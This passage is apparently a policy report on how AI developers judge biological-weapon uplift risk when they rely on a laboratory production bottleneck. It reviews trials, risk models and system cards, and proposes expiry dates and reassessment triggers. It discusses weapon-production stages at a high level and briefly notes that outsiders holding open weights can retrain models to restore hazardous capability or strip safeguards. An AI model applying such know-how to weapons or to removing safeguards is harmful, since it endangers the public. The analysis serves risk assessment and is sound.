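# Expiry dates and reassessment triggers for AI risk judgments that rest on a production bottleneck

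## What it means to rest a risk judgment on a production bottleneck

Companies that build large AI models usually test each new one before release for how much it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Even if a model does well on these tests, the company can decide that releasing it adds little risk, reasoning that someone still has to make the weapon, which takes equipment, materials and hands-on skill that a chatbot doesn't supply. If most would-be misusers fail at physically making the weapon, that step is a production bottleneck. A bottleneck judgment is a finding that a model's risk is acceptable because a production bottleneck still holds.

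A risk judgment that rests on a production bottleneck is partly about the model and partly about laboratories. It can be right when a company makes it and wrong later, even if nobody changes the model, because prices change, new laboratory services open, and more people learn the techniques.

The idea behind these judgments is a common one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with participants who had never worked in a biology laboratory, lists the skill to carry out complex procedures among the main barriers that stop novices from making biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, gives "material barriers to weapons production" as one reason why high test scores are hard to convert into an estimate of real risk. (Developers have not always leaned on the argument.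 In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices.)

### The stages of an attempt

In outline, a misuse attempt has four stages: planning it, acquiring what it needs, producing the weapon, and using it. Researchers divide the process in different ways. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses six stages for biological weapons and labels each by the kind of barrier it presents. At some stages the barrier is mainly information, which a language model can supply. At others it is physical or a matter of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn through practice and by working with someone who already has it.

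The binding stage is the one that currently limits overall success. Anterola and colleagues find it among the stages that depend on physical work and tacit knowledge. They include acquisition and delivery in that group as well as making the weapon, so a claim that production is the bottleneck is somewhat narrower than theirs.

Uplift is how much using an AI model increases a person's chance of success, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the word is most often used more loosely, to mean a change in human capability or performance that comes from access to AI. Safety researchers use it when considering whether that change creates or amplifies risk, while researchers who study human performance use it without implying risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*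 (2025) defines uplift more strictly, as the difference in risk with and without the AI assistant. Experts estimate how long misusers would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time in each case. The calculation uses time spent on the attempt rather than calendar dates, so the estimates hold for laboratories as they were when the experts made them.

A model can also help a great deal at a stage that isn't binding. That help is latent uplift, which adds little risk now but would add more if the binding stage became easier. For example, if hardly anyone can carry out even a good plan, a model that turns poor plans into good ones provides mostly latent uplift.

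Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of tools already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) frames it as a comparison with earlier technologies, closed models, or some other relevant reference point. The estimate depends on which reference point is used. A model may give a person large uplift over a search engine, but if a comparable model is already free to download, its release may add almost no marginal risk, even if the total risk is large.

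A company's options if the judgment fails depend on how it released the model. A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can change or withdraw access. Open weights are model parameters published for download, which the developer cannot recall. Anterola and colleagues express this difference as a multiplier on expected harm. They set it at 1 for ordinary public access to a hosted model and below 1 for more restricted access. They allow it to exceed 1 for open weights, because anyone with the weights can copy the model, train it further, remove its safety layers or build it into autonomous tools. They call this a simplifying assumption, and their values for cyber risk are their own priors rather than measurements.

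### How the stages combine

Whether help with planning matters while production is hard depends on how the stages combine, and the two obvious rules for combining them give different answers. In an example with an invented model and invented numbers, a would-be misuser's probability of planning successfully is 0.2 without Model M and 0.8 with it. Production succeeds with probability 0.01 either way. For simplicity, we assume that acquisition and use always succeed.

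If the stage probabilities multiply, the overall probability of success rises from 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 to 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, a gain of 0.006. If the weakest stage alone determines the result, the overall probability stays at 0.01.

Suppose production becomes easier and succeeds with probability 0.5, while Model M stays unchanged. Under multiplication, the model now raises the probability of success from 0.1 to 0.4. Under the weakest-stage rule, it raises the probability from 0.2, where planning is now the weakest stage, to 0.5, where production is again the weakest stage but at a much higher level than before. The gain is 0.3 under both rules.

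That the two rules agree is an accident of choosing 0.5. The values in between show how differently they get there:

| Chance that production succeeds | Gain from Model M if stages multiply | Gain from Model M if the weakest stage decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under multiplication, the model's contribution grows in step with production success from the start. Under the weakest-stage rule, the model adds nothing until production is as easy as unaided planning, and then its contribution rises quickly. A long quiet period should therefore give little reassurance to someone who believes the weakest-stage rule, because the rule predicts one right up until the judgment fails.

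It also matters whether an assessor reports a difference or a ratio. If the stages' success probabilities multiply, a person with Model M is four times as likely to succeed as a person without it at both dates. A study would therefore report "fourfold uplift" each time, even though the absolute gain grew fiftyfold.

If a thousand people make the attempt without the model, 200 can plan it and 10 can do the production. Multiplication assumes that these abilities are unrelated, so about 2 of the 10 who can produce can also plan, and Model M raises that to 8. The weakest-stage rule assumes that all 10 producers were already among the 200 planners. In that case, they succeed with or without the model, and the 600 people who can plan only with its help all fail at production.

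Laboratory skill and the knowledge to plan tend to come together, since the same training gives both, but not always. If 10 people in a thousand could manage production and 6 of them could already plan, Model M's help with planning could add at most 4 successes per thousand. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the stages, each conditional on success at all the earlier ones. They estimate these probabilities separately for actors of different skill to account for the overlap in ability, but they still list it as an open question whether experts' estimates capture the dependence between stages.

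A stage can also partly succeed, which a pass-or-fail chain doesn't capture. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own models of computer attacks, where partial success at one step can change the odds at a later one. The same could be true of a weapons attempt. An excellent plan might make production easier than an adequate one would, in which case Model M would also raise the 0.01.

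Some stages can be completed by more than one route. Anterola and colleagues treat acquisition and delivery this way, and compute the chance that at least one route works as one minus the product of all the routes' failure chances. If an assessor finds that one route works 10% of the time, and three other independent routes are equally hard, the stage succeeds about 34% of the time, so assessing only one route makes the barrier seem stronger than it is.

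The bottleneck argument is still basically sound. When the stage probabilities are multiplied, the chance of overall success can't exceed the chance of success at the hardest stage, so a hard production stage limits how much help with other stages can add. With production at 0.01, even a perfect planning model could add no more than 0.008. But the limit isn't zero, and it rises when production gets easier.

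For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) interviewed biology and biosecurity experts. Many said that no single technical step would block every attempt today, and that removing any one step would not guarantee success. They preferred to think of several imperfect layers of defence. On that view, removing one layer matters less when the others are strong, and removing several at once has a multiplied effect. In the example, if acquiring succeeded only one time in twenty, easier production would give Model M a gain of 0.015 under multiplication rather than 0.3, and no gain under the weakest-stage rule.

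The stage probabilities also leave out how many people try. Anterola and colleagues compute expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. Righetti reports that the usual explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is technical difficulty, which partly explains why people rarely attempt it. If so, easier production would probably increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, but the Model M example counts only the change in the chance of success.

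### A statement about a date

Suppose a developer tests Model M while production stands at 0.01 and reports "no meaningful uplift". That statement is correct under the weakest-stage rule and defensible under multiplication, depending on how many people try and how much harm a success would do. Once production stands at 0.5, the same statement about the same model is false. The finding depends on laboratory conditions at the time of the test as well as on the model, so it needs a date.

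Published claims about the barrier tend to use the word "remain", which describes current conditions, so anyone who relies on these claims has to keep checking whether they still hold. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that substantial expertise and resources "remain necessary barriers". In September 2026, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, still found that tacit knowledge and physical execution "remain substantial barriers", but they also saw the barriers between digital design and physical realisation narrowing. Anterola and colleagues come to the same view from their model of stages, calling the reassurance a weakest link offers "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*,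 similarly conclude that AI is progressing too fast for anyone to expect an assessment of real-world risk to stay fixed for long.

### What can make the judgment false

A bottleneck judgment can go out of date if someone improves the model after release, users learn to get more out of it, or the laboratory work becomes easier.

Improving a model after release means training it further. The October 2025 interim update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of the biggest recent gains in capability to techniques that developers apply after initial training. Outsiders can also apply such techniques if they have the model's weights. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who recovered a modest ability in a biological model by training it further on the kind of hazardous data its developers had deliberately left out.

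Users can also get more from a model without changing its parameters, by writing better prompts, taking the majority answer from many attempts, or adding software that lets the model plan and call other tools. Bengio and colleagues call these methods inference-time enhancements, and Chan and colleagues add that the software can make a system more capable than the model alone. A developer who tested only the model has therefore tested less than what people will eventually use.

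The laboratory barrier can fall with no change to the model or to how people use it. Bengio and colleagues write that cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers, and the spread of AI tools in biology may together diffuse some of the specialised knowledge and laboratory skill that used to stand in the way of weapons development. Anterola and colleagues expect automation to turn some physical barriers into informational ones, where language models are strong. The cause may well be another company's AI system. For whoever judged Model M, a rival's model that coaches people through laboratory work is a change in laboratory conditions.

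Assessors usually update an ageing assessment by testing the model again. This works fairly well for extra training and better use, because both change what a person with the model can do, and a repeated test with up-to-date tools has a fair chance of detecting that. But a repeated planning test would miss a fallen laboratory barrier altogether. Model M would still raise planning success from 0.2 to 0.8, so the assessor would conclude that nothing had changed. The fallen barrier changes the 0.01, which no planning test measures.

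A definition of danger can have the same flaw. Anterola and colleagues sketch a minimum threshold for biological risk that would count uplift only if it were concentrated at the stages they regard as binding now. This is reasonable because help at the other stages may leave overall success almost unchanged. But if production became easy and planning became the binding stage, a rule with a fixed list of binding stages would still exclude Model M's help with planning until somebody revised the list. Anterola and colleagues do name laboratory automation and access to cloud laboratories among the signals that monitors should watch.

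Anyone who wants to rely on a bottleneck judgment beyond the day of the test therefore has to record it with its load-bearing assumptions, the ones whose failure would overturn it. The judgment also needs an expiry date, after which nobody may rely on it unless someone has renewed it. Until then, someone has to watch indicators, which are measurable signs of whether a load-bearing assumption still holds, and act on reassessment triggers. A trigger is an event or indicator level, fixed in advance, that requires a new assessment before the expiry date. When a trigger fires for a hosted model, the developer re-evaluates the model and can still restrict it. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide before publishing the weights, and that decision has to allow for laboratories that don't exist yet.

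## The evidence that production is the bottleneck, and how fast it ages

The judgment that production is the bottleneck depends on two claims, that most people who tried the laboratory work would fail and that the model doesn't help them enough to change that. A study can give good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for the other, and either claim can go out of date.

### A laboratory trial with novices

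The most direct evidence on both comes from an eight-week randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen requests.

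The tasks followed the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus, and the main measure counted only people who managed all three. The laboratory supplied equipment and a stock of materials, some of them irrelevant, so participants had to work out what they needed. They received goals and safety training but no protocols or instruction in technique. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked.

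Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The AI group did better on several intermediate measures. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

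On the first claim, the internet group's result is good evidence that the work is hard for novices, since 71 of 76 people failed even with a working laboratory and the right materials. Five successes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The observed rate was 6.6%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 15%.

The trial tested skill and the knowledge of which materials to choose. Participants didn't have to acquire the materials, set up a laboratory, or get past any outside controls, so a real attempt would be harder in those ways. It might be easier in other ways, because participants had at most 156 hours and weren't allowed to study at home or ask other people for help, and a determined person wouldn't have those limits.

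### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence on the second claim than it looks. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. The actual rates were near 6%, which left only nine successes to compare. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better than the internet group.

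The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if AI had an effect of that size, a null result was the more likely outcome.

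How much this should reassure a developer depends on how much uplift would overturn its judgment. The pooled estimate makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task. This gives some support to a judgment that only an increase that large would overturn, but it doesn't help if a doubling would be enough, because 2 is well inside the interval. In the same analysis, the probability that AI helped at all is about 86%, so the trial is better read as showing "probably a little" uplift than "no uplift".

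The AI comparison will probably age faster than the internet group's result. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while the trial was still running, and the paper came out six months after the last session. The models' own mistakes also held participants back. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences or materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make significantly fewer such errors. Users may get better too, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. However, people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, which is what OpenAI tried to produce for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

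The internet group's result would go out of date if kits, equipment or teaching materials improved. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, so better free videos could raise the baseline without AI.

### What developers' verdicts rest on

Developers' published risk judgments about their own models rest on a production bottleneck less than one might expect. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stricter protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the protections because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It didn't name a step at which misusers would still fail, so this wasn't a bottleneck judgment.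 Anthropic called the decision "provisional" but gave no date in that statement for revisiting it.

Ho and Berg (2025) quote that reasoning in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. They looked at eight developers' biological evaluations. Written tests were common, and models already had near-perfect scores on most of the public ones. Ho and Berg think a poor score on such a test is reassuring but a good score is hard to interpret, because the tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

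Trials with people also often tested only written work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Since nobody had to carry out a plan, the trial couldn't show whether production was a bottleneck. The scores can also be hard to interpret. For Opus 4, Anthropic's threshold in its acquisition trial was five times the internet-only score of 25%. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%.

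Ho and Berg identify two physical barriers that the evaluations mostly missed: hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They aren't sure that either is decisive, because expert virologists don't seem to consider hands-on skill much more important than other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to suitable facilities. They conclude that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that models could help amateurs make weapons but couldn't rule it out either, so Anthropic's precautions were largely justified. They suggest more thorough studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. Hong and colleagues have since tested the first barrier, but they supplied the laboratory, so the case that access is a barrier still depends on expert opinion.

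By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and relied on safeguards to keep the risk low. It found that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

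The CB-2 verdict is mainly a judgment about the model, because the shortcomings that counted most were "weak open-ended ideation" and "poor strategic judgment". A better model could overcome both without any change in laboratories, and easier laboratory work would not fix them.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold does depend on laboratories in one respect, because it is defined by the expertise "that is currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons. If automated laboratory services made that expertise less necessary, a model could fail to replace the experts and still help a team succeed. The system card also describes an exercise in which five teams of three drew up attack scenarios with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but the least with acquisition and production, and every plan had critical gaps. Some of that help is latent uplift, which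 would matter more if production became easier.

Anthropic set no expiry date for its conclusions on Mythos 5 and named no laboratory condition that would lead it to reassess them. It promised more analysis in an upcoming Risk Report, a regular publication covering all its models at the time.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, from the same month is closer to a bottleneck judgment. Anthropic considered the model's uplift to people who "otherwise lack the ability" to develop such weapons to be limited, and said it was uncertain. As laboratory work gets easier, some people leave that group because they gain the ability without AI, and others come close enough for the model's help to make the difference.

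In its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its models, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, also reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic then used this result to rule out CB-2 for two smaller models. It found Sonnet 5.5 less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests and applied the same conclusion to it. It ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 and reasoned that the model hadn't reached CB-2 because more capable Anthropic models hadn't. It lists difficulty with longer, open-ended research tasks as a limitation of both smaller models. The summary gives no date or condition that would cause the conclusions about these two models to lapse. The reasoning is sensible while the conclusion about Opus 5.5 holds, but if it no longer held, the other two conclusions would both lose much of their support.

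Verdicts like these can also be slow to renew. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of another Anthropic verdict from 2026, notes that the verdict depends on human-intensive evaluations. Exercises with experts take more time and money to repeat than automated tests, so an assessor is more likely to put off repeating them.

### The part of a risk model that dates

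None of this gives the chance of an attack. Righetti estimated it for one scenario, in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus that causes an epidemic. The model has six parameters. Righetti sets the first four separately for biologists with a laboratory PhD, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and for a larger group of others. These are the central values for STEM graduates, together with the last two parameters, which are the same for everyone:

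| Parameter | Baseline | With AI help in the laboratory and in planning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Share who would still be caught or stopped | 33% | 33% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attack grows into an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Possible deaths in that case | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

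The right-hand column assumes that a future AI system can coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, and that nobody adds further safeguards. The annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

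All these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and from 0.15% to 13% with the AI help, so the top of the baseline interval is above the central estimate with the AI help. The reviewers' intervals are wide too, at 0.01% to 1% and 0.1% to 3.3%. Treating any of these figures as a forecast would be unreasonable, but the model does show which inputs matter.

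The share of people who could do the laboratory work is the parameter that changes most and the one most likely to go out of date. Righetti attributes the rise to an AI coach, but the arithmetic would be the same if the cause were simpler kits, better teaching videos or a service that did part of the work. If the share among STEM graduates rose from 1% to 2% with no new AI model, their contribution to the risk would double, and a developer still using the 2025 baseline would underestimate it by half.

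The risk rises less than the number of people able to do the work. Across all three groups, the number who could engineer a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the probability of an epidemic rises about sevenfold. Most of the newly able people are in groups that Righetti considers much less likely to try than trained biologists.

Righetti's estimates of these barriers come from case studies, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews, not from direct measurement. The laboratory share assumes that people already have the equipment. The share who would be caught or stopped depends on outside controls, so it would become outdated if those controls became stronger or weaker.

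The trial by Hong and colleagues gives a partial check on the laboratory share. Righetti defined the laboratory half of the AI scenario as a randomised trial finding that an extra 10% of STEM graduates could make a virus of a given complexity. In the 2025 trial the AI group did 1.4 percentage points worse than the internet group, and a rough 95% interval runs from 10 points worse to 7 points better. So although the trial was too small to rule out a doubling, it does count against a ten-point gain. The models of mid-2025 probably didn't meet Righetti's threshold, at least for novices with eight weeks to work. (Righetti is also a senior author of the trial, so the two sources aren't fully independent.)

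### Whether hands-on skill is a lasting barrier

How small the laboratory share is, and how long it will stay small, depends on how hard tacit knowledge is to acquire, which has long been disputed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of biological weapons programmes, has argued that hands-on skill is a lasting barrier. Her best evidence is that even state programmes with money and trained scientists struggled, because much of the skill stayed with the people and teams who had it and didn't transfer through documents. If she is right, a chatbot that supplies better documents leaves most of the barrier in place. The barrier has also outlasted textbooks and the internet, which is some reason to expect it to outlast chatbots. But those programmes had no online video or tutor that could answer questions at any hour, so their history may be a poor guide to what a novice can learn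 now.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in 2025 that the tacit knowledge barrier is overstated. The best argument for their view is that much of what people call tacit just hasn't been written down, and a learner who can keep asking questions can have it explained in words. Chan and colleagues report this argument and the claim that frontier models can already guide a user accurately through making a live virus. Ho and Berg make the related point that bodily skill is only one form of tacit knowledge, so they think high scores on tests of practical know-how should still worry people who regard tacit knowledge in general as the barrier.

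But accurate guidance doesn't guarantee that the user succeeds. Chan and colleagues cite a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Hong and colleagues chose models partly for their performance on this test, but still found no significant gain in completed work.

Their trial also gives some support to Brent and McKelvey. Experts had expected novices to find growing cells hard, because it depends on sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without one. Far fewer people completed the DNA and virus tasks than the researchers had expected, but part of the trouble in the DNA task was choosing the right materials, which depends on information. So the low completion rate doesn't only reflect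 how hard the handwork is, and a model that made fewer mistakes might raise it.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the evidence for AI biorisk was thin. They reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. One had no comparison with people using only the internet. Two found no statistically significant uplift, and the fourth, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" without making clear whether it was statistically significant. The same contractor was involved in three of the four. Peppin and colleagues also stressed that getting information is only an early stage of an attack, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for the later stages.

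Thin evidence of uplift doesn't show that the barrier holds, though. The studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed tested information and planning, so they couldn't detect help with laboratory work or confirm that such work stops people. The figure of 30,000 also depends on who is included. It comes partly from earlier work by Righetti, whose 2025 model includes people without a laboratory PhD and estimates 89,000, with a 90% interval from 23,000 to 405,000.

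Part of the review is now out of date. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected information from language models to the later stages of an attempt. Hong and colleagues published one 14 months later, and its main result fits the review's claim that information is only one stage.

Automation could make much of the dispute irrelevant. Chan and colleagues describe a system in which AI agents and a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people do by hand. They also cite a 2026 study of computer-based tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. They caution against comparing that figure directly with laboratory results, but it is a rough indication of how much AI could help if automation turned physical barriers into informational ones, as Anterola and colleagues expect. Even if Ben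 Ouagrham-Gormley is right that the skill is hard to learn, a bottleneck judgment that relied on that difficulty would then fail, because a misuser would need access to a machine instead of the skill.

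## Writing the judgment down so that it can be checked later

If a developer writes only that "production remains the bottleneck", a later reviewer can't tell which people the developer had in mind, how many of them it expected to fail, or how old its evidence was. Some people will always fail at laboratory work, so the developer could defend the same sentence after almost any change in laboratories.

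A testable record states the claim, the actor it concerns, the barrier it relies on, and the evidence with its date. It lists the assumptions the judgment depends on, an indicator for each, and the conditions that would end the judgment. It also needs an owner, an expiry date, and a fixed rule for what happens if the judgment lapses. Most of these fields come from military planning and safety engineering.

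### Finding the load-bearing assumptions

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army's long-range plans. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from an existing plan and looks for the assertions about the future that the plan depends on. It counts an assumption as important if the organisation would have to change its plan significantly if the assumption were false. Dewar calls these assumptions load-bearing in a later book of the same title.

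The test can give surprising answers. The Army's plan assumed that it would fight alongside allies, and the Army had spent a lot of money preparing to do so. Dewar and colleagues still didn't count this assumption as important, because the Army would have operated the same way without allies. They did count the assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective, because the plan depended on them.

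The same test works on Model M, the invented model that raises the chance of planning successfully from 0.2 to 0.8 while production succeeds with probability 0.01. Suppose its developer will accept a model that adds up to 0.03 to the chance that an attempt succeeds (this limit is also invented). If the stage probabilities multiply, Model M adds 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. Even if nobody could plan without Model M and everybody could with it, the gain would be only 0.01, so no mistake about planning can overturn the judgment while production stays at 0.01. Production success is the load-bearing estimate, because the gain reaches the 0.03 limit if production success rises to 0.05.

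The assumptions that matter may not be written down. Dewar and colleagues read the Army's planning documents, interviewed their writers, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implied. Among the examples they published, only the implied ones were arguably important. A bottleneck judgment can also have implied assumptions, such as that misusers have to do the laboratory work themselves, or that no other company's AI system will guide them through it.

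To find out what might change, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's role in it. A developer could ask people who run laboratories which ten questions they would want answered, after two years asleep, before signing this judgment again. Someone who asks whether beginners can now pay for the work as a service has found an implied assumption. Dewar and colleagues thought outsiders might be better than insiders at this step.

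An assumption can also fail in several ways. The Army had once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and Dewar and colleagues list five ways in which that could have stopped being true. They note that planners wouldn't have picked the one that happened, the disappearance of the threat, as the most plausible. Production could also become easier in a way that nobody has thought of, so the condition that ends the judgment should cover success by any route. (Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have a duty to state such conditions.)

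### Getting from the evidence to the claim

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Its four parts are objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For Model M, the objective is to stay within the 0.03 limit, the evidence is a set of test results, and the scope covers who the claim is about and how long it holds.

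The argument explains why the evidence is enough to show that the objective has been met, and it is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI safety case template that attached evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.

The developer has to write down which rule it used to combine the stages, because the rule can change when the judgment ends. Under the weakest-stage rule, Model M's gain reaches 0.03 only when production success reaches 0.23. Two assessors with the same evidence and the same limit could therefore end the judgment at different points, at 5 successes in 100 if they multiply the stages or at 23 in 100 if they use the weakest-stage rule. Multiplication gives the earlier warning, so it is the safer choice when nobody knows which rule is right.

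Buhl and colleagues say the scope of a safety case should include any time limit, such as two years, and the changes that would require an updated case. In their example, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must prepare a new safety case. They also suggest updating the case when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. These examples all concern the model and its safeguards. The scope could also include a change in laboratories, but the developer would have to think of adding it.

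Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing systems they have already built. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers are supposed to maintain the case from the start of development until they retire the system. Without that work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made. Buhl and colleagues recommend keeping a case up to date throughout a system's life, but Feakins and colleagues think that paper covers this too briefly.

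This is a fair criticism of a bottleneck judgment that nobody looks at after release. But Feakins and colleagues' own example of reducing chemical and biological risk is also about the model. They trace the dangerous capability to the training data and propose further training and guardrails as remedies. Two tools they recommend would still transfer well. An organisation uses a hazard log to track the hazards it must deal with, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

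Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they can create a false sense of assurance. A complete record makes a judgment easier to check, but the judgment can still be wrong.

### Linking a claim to an indicator

A safety case becomes dynamic when its claims are linked to measurements that someone keeps updating. Makers of self-driving cars do this with Safety Performance Indicators, which the UL 4600 safety standard requires. Each indicator links a measured quantity and a threshold to a particular claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post about the standard, gives collisions as an example of a lagging indicator, which shows harm that has already happened. Pedestrians missed by a sensor are a leading indicator, which can give a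 warning before anyone is hurt.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) says that when an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim attached to it should count as false. Engineers should then look for the cause and work out how much the risk has increased. They may revise the safety case, change the vehicle, or restrict how it operates, from lowering its speed to grounding the whole fleet. The top claim, that the vehicle is safe enough, doesn't automatically fail, because other safety measures may still hold.

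Suppose a new trial finds that 8 in 100 novices can complete production. The claim in Model M's assessment that fewer than 5 in 100 can do so is now false, and the reviewer recalculates the gain as 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048, which is over the limit. But if a free model from another company has meanwhile raised planning success without Model M from 0.2 to 0.7, the gain is only 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008. The claim about Model M's marginal risk would still hold, even though the total risk had risen considerably. A changed indicator therefore means that someone has to redo the assessment. A reassessment trigger should fire before the claim becomes false, to leave time for that work.

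An indicator that hasn't crossed its threshold is weaker evidence than one that has. Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while its indicator looks normal, and that a warning can come too late. They suggest checking the indicators by looking for cases where a higher-level claim failed without a warning from any indicator below it. For Model M, this could be a trial in which many novices succeed although prices and services had seemed unchanged. The developer would then need better indicators as well as a new judgment. Ratiu and colleagues call their proposal initial work, so it supports trying the method but doesn't yet show that the method prevents harm.

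The method could use data from outside the developer, because a threshold works the same way whoever does the measuring. Getting that data is harder, because an AI company can't observe other people's laboratories the way a car manufacturer can collect data from its own vehicles. Dewar and colleagues had a similar problem with foreign weapons technology, which intelligence agencies could often monitor better than the Army's planners could. They used the term "signpost" for an event or threshold that shows an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. They advised planners to identify who should watch each signpost and to make sure the monitoring was feasible.

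They also wanted signposts to be clear and hard to fake. A company's announcement that beginners can now use its equipment may just be advertising, so an independent trial with beginners would be much better evidence.

### The record for Model M

The developer could fill in the record like this. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model M adds at most 0.03 to the chance that an attempt succeeds, if the stage probabilities multiply. The current estimate is 0.006. |
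| Actor | One person working alone, with no more than two weeks of laboratory experience |
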